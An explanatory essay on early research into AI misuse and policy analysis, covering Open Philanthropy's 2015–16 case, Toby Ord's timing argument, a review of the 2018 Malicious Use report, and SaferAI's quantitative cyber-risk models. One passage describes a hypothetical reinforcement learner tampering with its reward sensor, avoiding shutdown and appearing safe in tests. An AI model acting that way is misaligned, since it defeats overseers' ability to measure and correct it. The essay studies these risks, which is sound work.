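# Early research on AI misuse and its use in strategy and policy analysis

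## The case for starting before the technology exists

AI misuse research is the study of how people could deliberately use artificial intelligence to cause serious harm, and of ways to stop them or limit the damage. Related strategic and policy analysis deals with how AI could develop and what governments, companies and scientists should do about it. In 2015 and 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 (Berger 2026), made an early case for funding both fields. The fullest statement of that case is *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He did not think that the AI systems of 2016 posed the risks he described, but he argued that people could already prepare for them usefully.

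Karnofsky sorted the main dangers by intention. Misuse risk is the risk that someone, whether a criminal, terrorist, company or state, deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm. Misuse ranges in scale from a swindler cloning a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money to a group using a model to help design a virus. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, as when a self-driving car that learned on sunny streets fails to recognise a pedestrian in snow. The same event can fall into either category. For example, a break-in to a computer network is misuse if a gang directs the AI, and an accident if the AI breaks in while doing some other job.

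Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Daniel Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave while running Open Philanthropy's programme on the subject, suggested that systems might qualify if they automate scientific research or run companies and parts of government on their own. He counted it as misuse if a government or company with a strong lead in AI used that lead against most people's interests.

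Strategic analysis is the study of how AI development could unfold, what the main actors would do, and which actions would lead to better outcomes. Policy analysis is the comparison of particular rules, institutions or programmes by their likely effects, costs and feasibility. A town on a river needs both. Its engineers do strategic analysis when they ask how high the water could come in thirty years and whether the town upstream will build a dam, and its council does policy analysis when it weighs the price of a levee against a ban on building near the bank.

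### The 2015 report

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a cause report with the same main title as Karnofsky's later post, presents the results of a "shallow investigation", the organisation's term for a brief look at an area to decide whether it deserves a longer one. Much of the report concerns loss of control, the possibility that a very capable AI system causes a catastrophe by pursuing a badly chosen goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the argument for this danger the year before in his book *Superintelligence*.

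A few paragraphs covered weaponisation and social control. Governments could use machine learning to sift vast amounts of surveillance data. Cyberattacks could become a military or terrorist threat, especially as everyday devices went online. A state might also hand much of its military planning to AI. The harm could begin before such a system existed, because a rival that expected it might behave differently, which could affect nuclear deterrence.

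The organisations most active at the time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, had not made these scenarios a major focus. Open Philanthropy nonetheless judged them "potentially as important as the risks related to loss of control", though it had little evidence for this. Its footnote cites a conversation with one scientific adviser, Dario Amodei, who also approved the paragraph. Amodei was then a researcher at Baidu and now heads the AI developer Anthropic. He thought the military and geopolitical side might be among the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI, and among the hardest to address. Open Philanthropy closed with a list of questions for later, two of them directly about misuse: how large the risk is compared with loss of control, and what anyone could do about it, "especially in terms of policy research or advocacy".

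Open Philanthropy also raised the main objection to starting early. If the largest risks were decades away, the most important work would be done by whoever was working when the danger became visible, and anything done in 2015 might prove redundant or inefficient. It replied that many AI researchers in a survey by Müller and Bostrom gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. It also argued that a research field takes years to mature, so it has to start before it is needed, and that research on surveillance or autonomous weapons could be useful in the short term even if it never addressed the long-term problem. The last reply seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on the forecasts, but it covers only the misuse problems that already have a present-day version.

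### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky began by estimating the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036. He was moderately confident that it was at least 10%, but highly confident only that it was at least 1%.

Karnofsky then described how misuse could become catastrophic. Even an AI system that is not itself a weapon could enable or speed up the development of another, enormously powerful technology, which authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power could then use for their own ends. He called the potential damage "nearly limitless" and thought some of it might be permanent. The harm therefore depends on how much AI accelerates the other technology and on who obtains it, and he estimated neither. He also warned against letting misuse dominate people's view of AI, whose effects he expected to be good on the whole.

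Open Philanthropy compared causes by expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by what is at stake, so it considered even a small chance of such a large harm enough to justify starting early. A reader who thinks 10% is far too high, or who distrusts expected value when probabilities are low and stakes are enormous, can reject the argument without disputing the rest of it.

Then came the shortage of institutions. The few organisations working on AI risk in 2016 mostly had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. For strategy and policy Karnofsky wanted more institutions, with strong policy expertise, and he had three tasks for them:

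1. Consider different scenarios for transformative AI.
2. Work out how governments, corporations and individual researchers should react in each scenario.
3. Identify, together with AI researchers, signs that a particular scenario is becoming more likely.

The tasks depend on one another. If one state has a long lead in AI, the right conduct differs from what it would be if anyone could download the strongest model, and a plan for either situation is of little use if nobody notices in time which one is coming. Karnofsky thought this kind of thinking could start with nearer-term questions, such as how to minimise the misuse of advanced surveillance and drones.

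He was much less sure about early work on misuse and strategy, where he wrote "I preliminarily feel", than about technical work on accidents, where he had "come to believe" there was a substantial amount worth doing. For accidents, he could also list specific research problems: how a system might learn people's values by observing them, how to keep it from behaviour with unreasonably far-reaching effects, how to make it robust when conditions change, and how to verify formally what it will do. He worked through one problem for lay readers. A reinforcement learning system learns to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. If such a system became capable enough and had access to the world outside the game, it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and then by avoiding being switched off. The system might look safe in every test, because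 the strategy becomes available only once it is sophisticated enough to find it. Researchers in 2016 could already try to design a learner without this flaw.

The post gives misuse researchers no comparable starting point. Open Philanthropy was still having initial conversations about which misuse risks should concern it most. Karnofsky also feared that talk of misuse would lead to premature regulation, and he hoped that progress on accidents would help indirectly.

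The imbalance may come partly from whom he had been asking. In the preceding months Open Philanthropy had requested conversations with 35 AI and machine learning researchers outside its circle and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Such researchers can name open problems in reinforcement learning, but they are a less obvious source on how a government should respond to a rival's breakthrough, and most of them had not spent much time on the risks of advanced AI.

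Karnofsky's post also addressed readers who doubted that any particular project would pay off. He argued that philanthropy is well placed to support a field steadily over many years, and that having more knowledgeable people could matter later even if their early papers did not. A year later, Dewey reported that such a field was hard to build for strategy. He wanted people who could say what influential actors should do in different scenarios, but conceded that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". The work required knowledge of geopolitics, the history of technology and a fair amount of machine learning, and he could find no academic discipline that combined them. The technical side was easier because computer science departments already employed people with the right skills. By then, Open Philanthropy had made large grants to groups under Stuart Russell in Berkeley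 and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

### The position in late 2026

Ten of Karnofsky's twenty years have passed, and part of the problem he described as a future one is already here. AI developers set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they think a model needs stronger protection. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) noted that in February 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described their models as approaching such thresholds for help with biological weapons. By late 2026 developers were releasing models that they themselves placed at or above a danger threshold. Transformative AI in the full sense has not arrived, though Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says it "may arrive soon", potentially within a few years. Researchers can now test some misuse risks on real systems, but for the largest ones they still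 rely on argument and forecasting, much as Karnofsky did.

Funding for work on AI risk has grown enormously since 2015. That year, Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, for regranting to researchers, was a major event in the field, and it drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each ran on roughly $1 million a year. By May 2025, Open Philanthropy's programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed more than 320 grants totalling over $450 million. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

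Those totals don't show how much goes to misuse research or policy analysis. Biosecurity is the nearest proxy, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026, but that budget also covers protective equipment and clean air. The largest AI grants that Coefficient Giving highlights mostly concern accidents: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, comes closer to Karnofsky's third task.

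The funder's calls for proposals show more clearly how Karnofsky's agenda has developed. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance listed deliberate misuse by malicious people as one route to catastrophe. Its six subject areas included "strategic analysis and threat modeling" and "policy development", which meant proposals for government policy detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity was more direct about misuse, and far more specific than anything he could offer in 2016. It sought tests of AI models credible enough to "unambiguously prompt action if they trigger", and safeguards that hold up under deliberate attack. One suggested project was an organisation that would regularly check whether a well-resourced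 group could get around the protections on leading models.

The governance call closed on 25 January 2026 and the biosecurity call on 11 May. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* page now lists funding for careers and capacity-building, and Project Tailwind, a programme for founders of new organisations in technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The funder still works on policy and misuse. Its governance staff now spend more of their time looking for gaps themselves, it has hired a new head of AI policy work in Washington, and its biosecurity team still reads proposals by email, though it sets a high bar.

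Other funders have also entered the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts funding from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit with misuse among its priorities, at $30 million in 2025 and $100 million in 2026. It also projects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme on resilience to AI includes biosecurity and cybersecurity. Berger and Oehlsen list AI companies, the evaluation nonprofit METR, a British government department and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, among the contributors to safety policies built on advance commitments.

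There is still a shortage of institutions. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns", and in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* its staff write that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Coefficient Giving has reason to stress these gaps because it is recruiting founders, but Karnofsky found in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and that is still true after budgets have grown a hundredfold.

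Early research may inform a later government decision through several steps. Researchers build threat models, which describe who might do harm and how, and measure how much AI helps. Others build defences. Scenarios describe dangers and choices that may come next, and developers commit in advance to what they will do when a warning sign appears. A government eventually decides, with or without this material.

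## Which work is worth doing early

Some of this work loses most of its value if people do it too early, and some if they do it too late. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to distinguish the two kinds in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He wrote about existential risks in general, meaning those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI was his main example, and his reasoning applies to misuse and strategy as well as to technical research.

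### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's reason for waiting is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. He imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not knowing, but she had relied on luck when she could have waited for better information.

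But Ord also describes four effects that favour an early start. One is course setting. If a field is training the wrong kind of specialist, far fewer years of training are wasted when someone notices in the first year than when someone notices near the end. Another is self-improvement, which is why people usually get a degree at the start of a career. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep, including political influence and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

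Resources invested early can also grow. Money put in the stock market might buy twice as much labour two or three decades later. A movement can grow faster, by 10% a year or more, before levelling off once the most easily interested people have joined. Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred later hours of work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

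The last effect is serial depth. Some research may consist of stages that have to follow one another, just as even a large crew can't build the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how that compared with the loss from working on the wrong problem.

Ord found it "quite plausible" that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work which produces growth or corrects the direction is worth ten times as much now. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and Ord asked for quantitative models. He also allowed that some specialist research has to come early because it shows whether a risk is credible, wins over academics who would otherwise ignore the subject, or gives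 a movement something concrete to raise money for. In those cases its value comes from its effect on direction and growth, and the findings themselves may not matter much.

### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a danger is twenty years away and a researcher spends an hour today on one specific problem. An hour spent on the right problem just before the danger arrives would be worth 1. If there is a 0.3 chance that today's problem turns out to be relevant, and a 0.4 chance that nobody else would have solved it, the early hour is worth 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If better tools would also have halved the effort by then, it is worth 0.06, which is below Ord's tenth.

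Now suppose she spends the hour on recruiting or training, and the resulting capacity grows by 10% a year. After twenty years, it will provide 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 hours of work on whatever problem turns out to matter. At that rate, reaching Ord's factor of ten would take about 24 years. Reaching his hundred hours in twenty years would require growth of 26% a year, which would be hard to sustain.

With the danger only three years away, researchers can see it better, so the chance of relevance might rise to 0.8. Others have less time to step in, so the chance that nobody else does the work might rise to 0.7. The specific hour then keeps 0.56 of its value, while capacity grows only to 1.33. Capacity still leads, but by a factor of 2.4 instead of 56. If recruits need two years of training before they can contribute, however, they work for only one of the three years, so the 1.33 shrinks to 0.44 and the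 specific hour is worth more. Over twenty years, the same delay removes only a tenth of the total.

| Value of one hour spent now | Danger in 20 years | Danger in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Specific research | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Capacity, with no training time | 6.7 | 1.33 |
| Capacity, with two years of training | 6.1 | 0.44 |

On these numbers, the two kinds of work are equally worthwhile when training takes about 21 months. With three years to go, it would still make sense to spend three months teaching an experienced virologist how language models work, but nobody would graduate from a new doctoral programme in time.

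The example overstates the value of capacity because it discounts only specific research for what others would have done anyway. Funding has presumably grown since 2015 largely because AI itself became impressive and alarming, and an early recruiter deserves credit only for growth that would not have happened otherwise. Applying the same factor of 0.4 to capacity reduces the first 6.7 to 2.7, which is still 22 times the value of the specific research.

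### Misuse research and strategy analysis

Misuse research tied to a particular system goes out of date fastest. A filter that catches one model's harmful answers, or a detector for this year's faked videos, may be useless when new models come out. Knowledge of how attackers operate lasts longer. A group that wants to poison a water supply has to recruit people, obtain the poison and avoid the police, whatever software it uses. People who understand both machine learning and a field such as virology or network security count as capacity, since they can move to whichever threat turns out to be serious. Finding out which kinds of misuse are worst, and how misuse compares with loss of control, is course setting.

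Serial depth probably matters most for hardware. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), an early survey by 26 researchers, considered chips that would stop anyone from copying a trained model without deleting the original. Secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and as far as Brundage and colleagues knew, nobody had developed any for AI. Engineers would first have to produce a reference design and show that it resists tampering. Manufacturers would then have to adopt it despite the price, and the new chips would have to replace those already in use. These steps seem likely to take longer than Ord's couple of years.

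On Ord's account, strategy analysis should be worth doing early, because much of it is course setting. Karnofsky wanted institutions that could offer credible public analysis of whether and when governments should regulate AI, even if they only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future. A good answer to that question in 2016 could have changed what other people worked on for the next ten years.

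But parts of strategy work also go out of date, and they may do so faster than the technical parts. A plan for how Washington should respond if one company gets two years ahead depends on which company it is, who is president and where the chips come from. A draft law depends on the legislature that will vote on it. An analyst can list the plausible scenarios and the decisions each would force without knowing any of this, and the list will probably still be useful when those details have changed. The capacity this work needs is people who know both geopolitics and machine learning, whom Dewey couldn't find in 2017. Few people who know only one of these fields could learn the other in 21 months, so with a short horizon it may be better to have a diplomat and an engineer work together.

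### Will later researchers do it better?

The nearsightedness Ord describes is similar to the objection that Open Philanthropy raised against its own plans in 2015. Later researchers might do the same work anyway, making the early work redundant (the 0.4 in the example), or they might do it better because they can see the problem more clearly.

Karnofsky once gave a lot of weight to a version of this. He thought AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done today would be very unlikely to matter. He changed his mind partly because researchers persuaded him that some problems were worth working on whatever the date. He had also come to take seriously the chance of arrival within twenty years, which would leave less time for methods to change. This is a fair way to reason about expected value, but someone who works for the early scenario has to multiply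 the value of the work by the probability of that scenario, which Karnofsky put only somewhere above 10%.

Open Philanthropy's defence of building up a field in case advanced AI took decades amounts to Ord's argument from growth. The past decade has given some support to each side. Karnofsky worried that well-funded AI companies might pursue every useful angle and make philanthropy superfluous, and companies have taken on some of the work, such as setting danger thresholds. But if Coefficient Giving's staff are even half right about how much useful work nobody has started, fewer people have joined as the danger approached than the objection requires, and 0.4 is too low for many problems.

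### Surveillance and drones as practice

Karnofsky's idea of starting with surveillance and drones is attractive because researchers find out within a year or two whether their ideas work, and officials have a reason to talk to them. Whether the lessons also apply to much more powerful systems depends on what the lessons are about.

In 2018, according to Brundage and colleagues, a single company, DJI, had about 70% of the consumer drone market. A government could therefore raise the skill an attacker needed by imposing security standards on a few manufacturers, who could also program their drones to stay away from airports. AI software has no such bottleneck, since other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. But few companies can make the most advanced chips that run the software, and Brundage and colleagues suggested that governments might monitor computing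 hardware somewhat as they monitor nuclear material. Learning from drones to look for bottlenecks in manufacturing would therefore have been useful for AI too, unlike learning how to catch a drone in a net.

Google's spam filter also protects millions of people who know nothing about security, and it improves because Google can learn from so much mail. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has a similar advantage, since it can watch for abuse and cut off the abuser. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model where the developer can't monitor it.

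Studying surveillance is better preparation for the largest misuse risks than studying drones, because the misuser may be the government. Brundage and colleagues designed their political defences for democracies and thought that restraining authoritarian governments would be even harder. Better policing helps against criminals and terrorists, but not when the police are carrying out the abuse. The same difficulty arises in Dewey's scenario of a government that abuses its lead in AI. Working out how courts, whistleblowers and encryption can restrain a state that is watching its own citizens would be a start on that problem too.

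Policymakers can also carry over bad lessons from other fields. Like cryptography, AI consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. Officials might therefore copy the export controls that governments had applied to encryption. Brundage and colleagues regarded those controls as poor regulation, and advised governments to avoid similar controls on AI or adopt them very cautiously.

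### The 2018 forecast, eight years on

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is also a test of how much early foresight can achieve. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, which meant up to early 2023. Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Comparing the scenarios with the world of 2026 is generous in one way, because it gives them three extra years to come true.

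The central argument of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) was that AI could lower the labour cost of attacks. Attackers have usually had to choose between quantity and quality. Anyone can send a million identical emails about a lottery win, but almost nobody will fall for them. Spear phishing, in which the attacker studies one person and writes as a friend or colleague, works much better but takes skilled work for every victim. If AI does the research and writing, more people can carry out such attacks, more often, and against victims who were previously not worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues expected the same to happen in most kinds of cybercrime. They also expected new attacks, such as calls in a cloned voice, and thought that attacks in general would become harder to trace.

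When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at the Black Hat security conference expected one within twelve months. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI. In one competition, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A decade earlier, the winner of a contest between automated hacking systems, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had fared poorly against human experts. The two contests measured different things, but Brundage and colleagues were clearly right to expect rapid improvement. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end, and that was still uncertain in early 2026.

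Scams are harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the use of AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail as well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe it is remain scarce. The 2018 paper correctly predicted this kind of harm, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it was right about the amount.

Political manipulation seems to have developed more slowly than they feared. Their scenarios included personalised messages to voters in swing districts and floods of false information that would drown out the truth. By early 2026, experiments had shown that AI-generated content could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. Its use for manipulation in the real world had been documented but was not yet widespread.

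"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) described possible physical attacks, including swarms of drones and a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister. The International AI Safety Report 2026 groups malicious use under criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, with no separate heading for robots or drones. But it covers only general-purpose AI, so the missing heading is weak evidence that the forecast failed.

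The 2018 scenarios largely missed two of today's main concerns. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), published at the end of the five years they covered, has case studies of toxin generation, harmful images and spear phishing, but only spear phishing had been prominent in 2018. None of the scenarios features a pathogen or poison, and biology was discussed mainly as a field with useful experience of governing dangerous research. By 2026, general-purpose AI could supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, although it was hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still held people back.

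It is odder that Brundage and colleagues overlooked the harm from fake sexual images, because they had evidence of it. As they were finishing their report, people on Reddit began putting other people's faces into pornographic videos. The report included this under political security, as an early sign that video would stop being trustworthy evidence, but did not discuss the harm to the people whose faces appeared. Non-consensual intimate imagery is now among the documented harms, along with fraud and blackmail.

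Both misses fit Ord's account rather well. Among their physical threats, Brundage and colleagues listed AI that gives unskilled people abilities that used to take great skill, which is a fair description of the present worry about biological weapons. But the example they chose, a self-aiming sniper rifle, was the wrong one, and a defence designed around it in 2018 would have been wasted.

The recommendations in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) are difficult to score because most of them were questions for further research. The report called for red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and Coefficient Giving has since invited proposals for it. It also called for more rigorous tracking of AI progress, which Epoch AI now does. It raised the question of whether researchers should assess the risks of a result before publishing it, and the thresholds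 that developers set for new models partly serve that purpose. It also proposed central access, in which people use a capability through a provider's servers without getting the code. Most leading models now work that way, but the report deserves little of the credit, because companies have strong commercial reasons for central access and were already moving towards it in 2018. Central access is also not universal, since other developers release open-weight models.

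Its influence is easier to trace in how later researchers framed the subject. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", a phrase found word for word in the 2018 text. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) credits its definition of malicious use to Brundage and colleagues and cites their division of security into digital, physical and political. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) lists their work among the foresight studies it aims to complement with real-world data.

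The project also brought people together. Its authors included Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on these risks in 2015, Helen Toner, then at Open Philanthropy, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. They might well have done the same things without a workshop in Oxford, so this is only suggestive, but it is the kind of benefit Ord told people to expect from early research.

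### How much time is left

All of this depends on when advanced AI arrives. Ord relied on a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among the most prominent researchers it was 2050. Those dates are now 14 and 24 years away. Karnofsky's twenty-year horizon for transformative AI ends in 2036, though he also thought such AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". Coefficient Giving now thinks it could come within a few years. Human-level and transformative AI are not quite the same, but these estimates differ enough to change what people should do.

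If Coefficient Giving is right, misuse researchers should mostly work on models that exist now or will soon, and strategy analysts should write for officials already in office. Training for this work is worthwhile only if it is quick. If the largest dangers are fifteen or twenty years away, there is time to found research centres, train doctoral students and develop secure hardware, but most safeguards built for today's models will be obsolete before those dangers arrive. If they are a century away, nearly all specific research is premature, except what is needed to show that the risk is real. Ord expected career advice to move over the decades from movement building towards specialist work, and on the shorter forecasts that shift should already be happening.

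Most people are unsure which forecast to believe. In the worked example, choosing specific research gains about 0.12 if the danger is three years away, while choosing capacity gains almost 6 if it is twenty years away. On those figures, people should favour specific research only if they think the three-year horizon is at least about fifty times as likely as the twenty-year one.

That assumes an hour of work is worth the same in either case. In twenty years the field may be much larger, so one more hour would add less. If late hours are worth a tenth as much, the ratio falls from fifty to about five. Someone who is fairly confident of a short horizon could then reasonably stop recruiting and do the research.

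Judgments of the past decade also depend on forecasts. Twelve years after Ord's essay, the Effective Altruism Forum brought back its copy and asked readers whether the movement should have put more into funding, power and general expertise. One reader thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had repeatedly drained resources from its best sources of growth. Another admitted that their answer depended largely on believing that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

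Criminals already use AI for fraud and hacking, so safeguards against those uses are not early work, and the difficulty of foreseeing distant problems is no reason to delay them.

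## Modelling how misuse leads to harm

For crimes such as fraud and hacking, a threat model describes what the criminals do, which steps AI would make easier, and where someone could stop them. People who design safeguards need this information. For dangers that have not yet appeared, a threat model also turns a general worry about terrorists using AI into claims that other people can dispute.

An analyst might study ransomware, which is software that locks a company's files until the company pays. She first chooses the actor and the target, such as a moderately skilled gang and firms with about fifty employees. She then lists what the gang has to do, which is to break into the network, spread from the first computer to the important ones, and lock the files so that the firm can't restore them. Next, she looks for bottlenecks, the steps where most attempts fail or that take most of the gang's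 time. She asks where AI would help only after she has found these. A chatbot that writes better ransom notes changes very little, because gangs can already write them, but help with breaking in could change a lot if most attempts fail there. Finally, she compares the result with the baseline, which is what the gang would achieve with the search engines and hacking tools it already has.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, turn this reasoning into a procedure for quantifying risk. Their lists of actors, targets and types of cyberattack produced 560 combinations, too many to model. They therefore favour attacks that were common in the past, drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence site, and look for cases where AI seems likely to make a difference.

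Deciding how finely to divide an attack into steps is hard. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI models, and they show where a defence would help most. But an expert estimating whether a foreign intelligence service could get into a network draws on knowledge of many routes. If the question names one route, the expert leaves out the rest. Experts may also picture different routes, in which case their combined estimates describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

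Most of the numbers in such a model come from expert judgement, so it matters whether reviewers read them critically. In a small test of this, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, though it comes from only one reviewer.

### The harm formula

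SaferAI's main application so far is a study from December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It measures harm in dollars and calculates it from four factors:

**expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success**

The probability of success is itself a product. If an attack has *n* steps and the attacker has to complete all of them, then

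P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". The second term is the chance that the gang spreads through the network, given that it has already broken in.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 gangs each make two attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. AI then increases each of these four numbers somewhat.

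| Factor (invented numbers) | Baseline | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1.2m | 1.2 |
| Expected annual harm | $20m | $70.2m | 3.5 |

The harm is about 3.5 times as large, even though no factor rises by more than half, because the four uplifts multiply (1.3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 ≈ 3.5). An experiment that measured only how often attacks succeed would show an uplift of 1.5 and leave out most of the increase.

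The same problem affects danger thresholds based on a single factor. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of Magic, an AI developer that set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. Cheaper attacks cause more harm only if they lead to more attackers, more attempts or more effective ones, and a cost threshold doesn't measure how large those changes would be.

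To see what blocking one step would do, suppose the gangs' 10% is the product of a 0.4 chance of breaking in, a 0.5 chance of spreading and a 0.5 chance of locking the files. With AI, the first two rise to 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 0.15. If the AI developer stops its model from helping with break-ins, the first chance returns to 0.4 and the annual harm falls from $70 million to about $56 million. If companies instead improve their security until only a quarter of attempted break-ins succeed, the harm falls to $35 million. They would have to cut that share to about 14% to return to the original $20 million, because the other uplifts from AI remain.

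A defence that stopped every break-in would reduce the harm to zero, however much AI helped with the other steps. In practice, a gang that can't get in one way will try another. If it has two independent routes that work 30% and 20% of the time, its chance of getting in by at least one is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44, or 44%. Closing the better route still leaves it a 20% chance of getting in.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

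In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues choose scenarios, break each one down into the four factors, and estimate a baseline from past incidents and expert advice. They then choose tests of AI ability as indicators, estimate how each factor would change as AI models complete harder tasks in those tests, and combine the estimates into a total for each scenario.

The nine scenarios range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to the theft of secrets by states. The others are thefts of data and passwords, attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The steps within each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 kinds.

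The study's indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures how well a model can trick people. This gap matters because amateur phishing, the scenario with the largest uplift from AI, depends on that skill.

Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study to turn test results into estimates. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then answer again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because it alone required about 50 such estimates from each expert.

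For the others, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Murray and colleagues then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a possible value for each factor and multiplies them to produce a range of possible harms. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so it never mixes one expert's view of how often gangs attack with another's view of the damage.

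The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were even higher for a future AI that could solve every task in the two tests. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers.

Estimated harm fell in only two cases, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead a skilled attacker or slow the work down. The decline also reflects a flaw in the estimates, because the simulated experts replaced some very lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more even ones. A range from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10 has a higher average than a range from 5 to 15 with the same most likely value, so the average can fall even if nobody thinks a typical attack has become less harmful.

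The simulated experts and the human panel both estimated the risk of ransomware against small companies. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because one model played all five roles, so their answers weren't independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found similar agreement among models on a different question. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human experts showed no such convergence.

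The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking it into account, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

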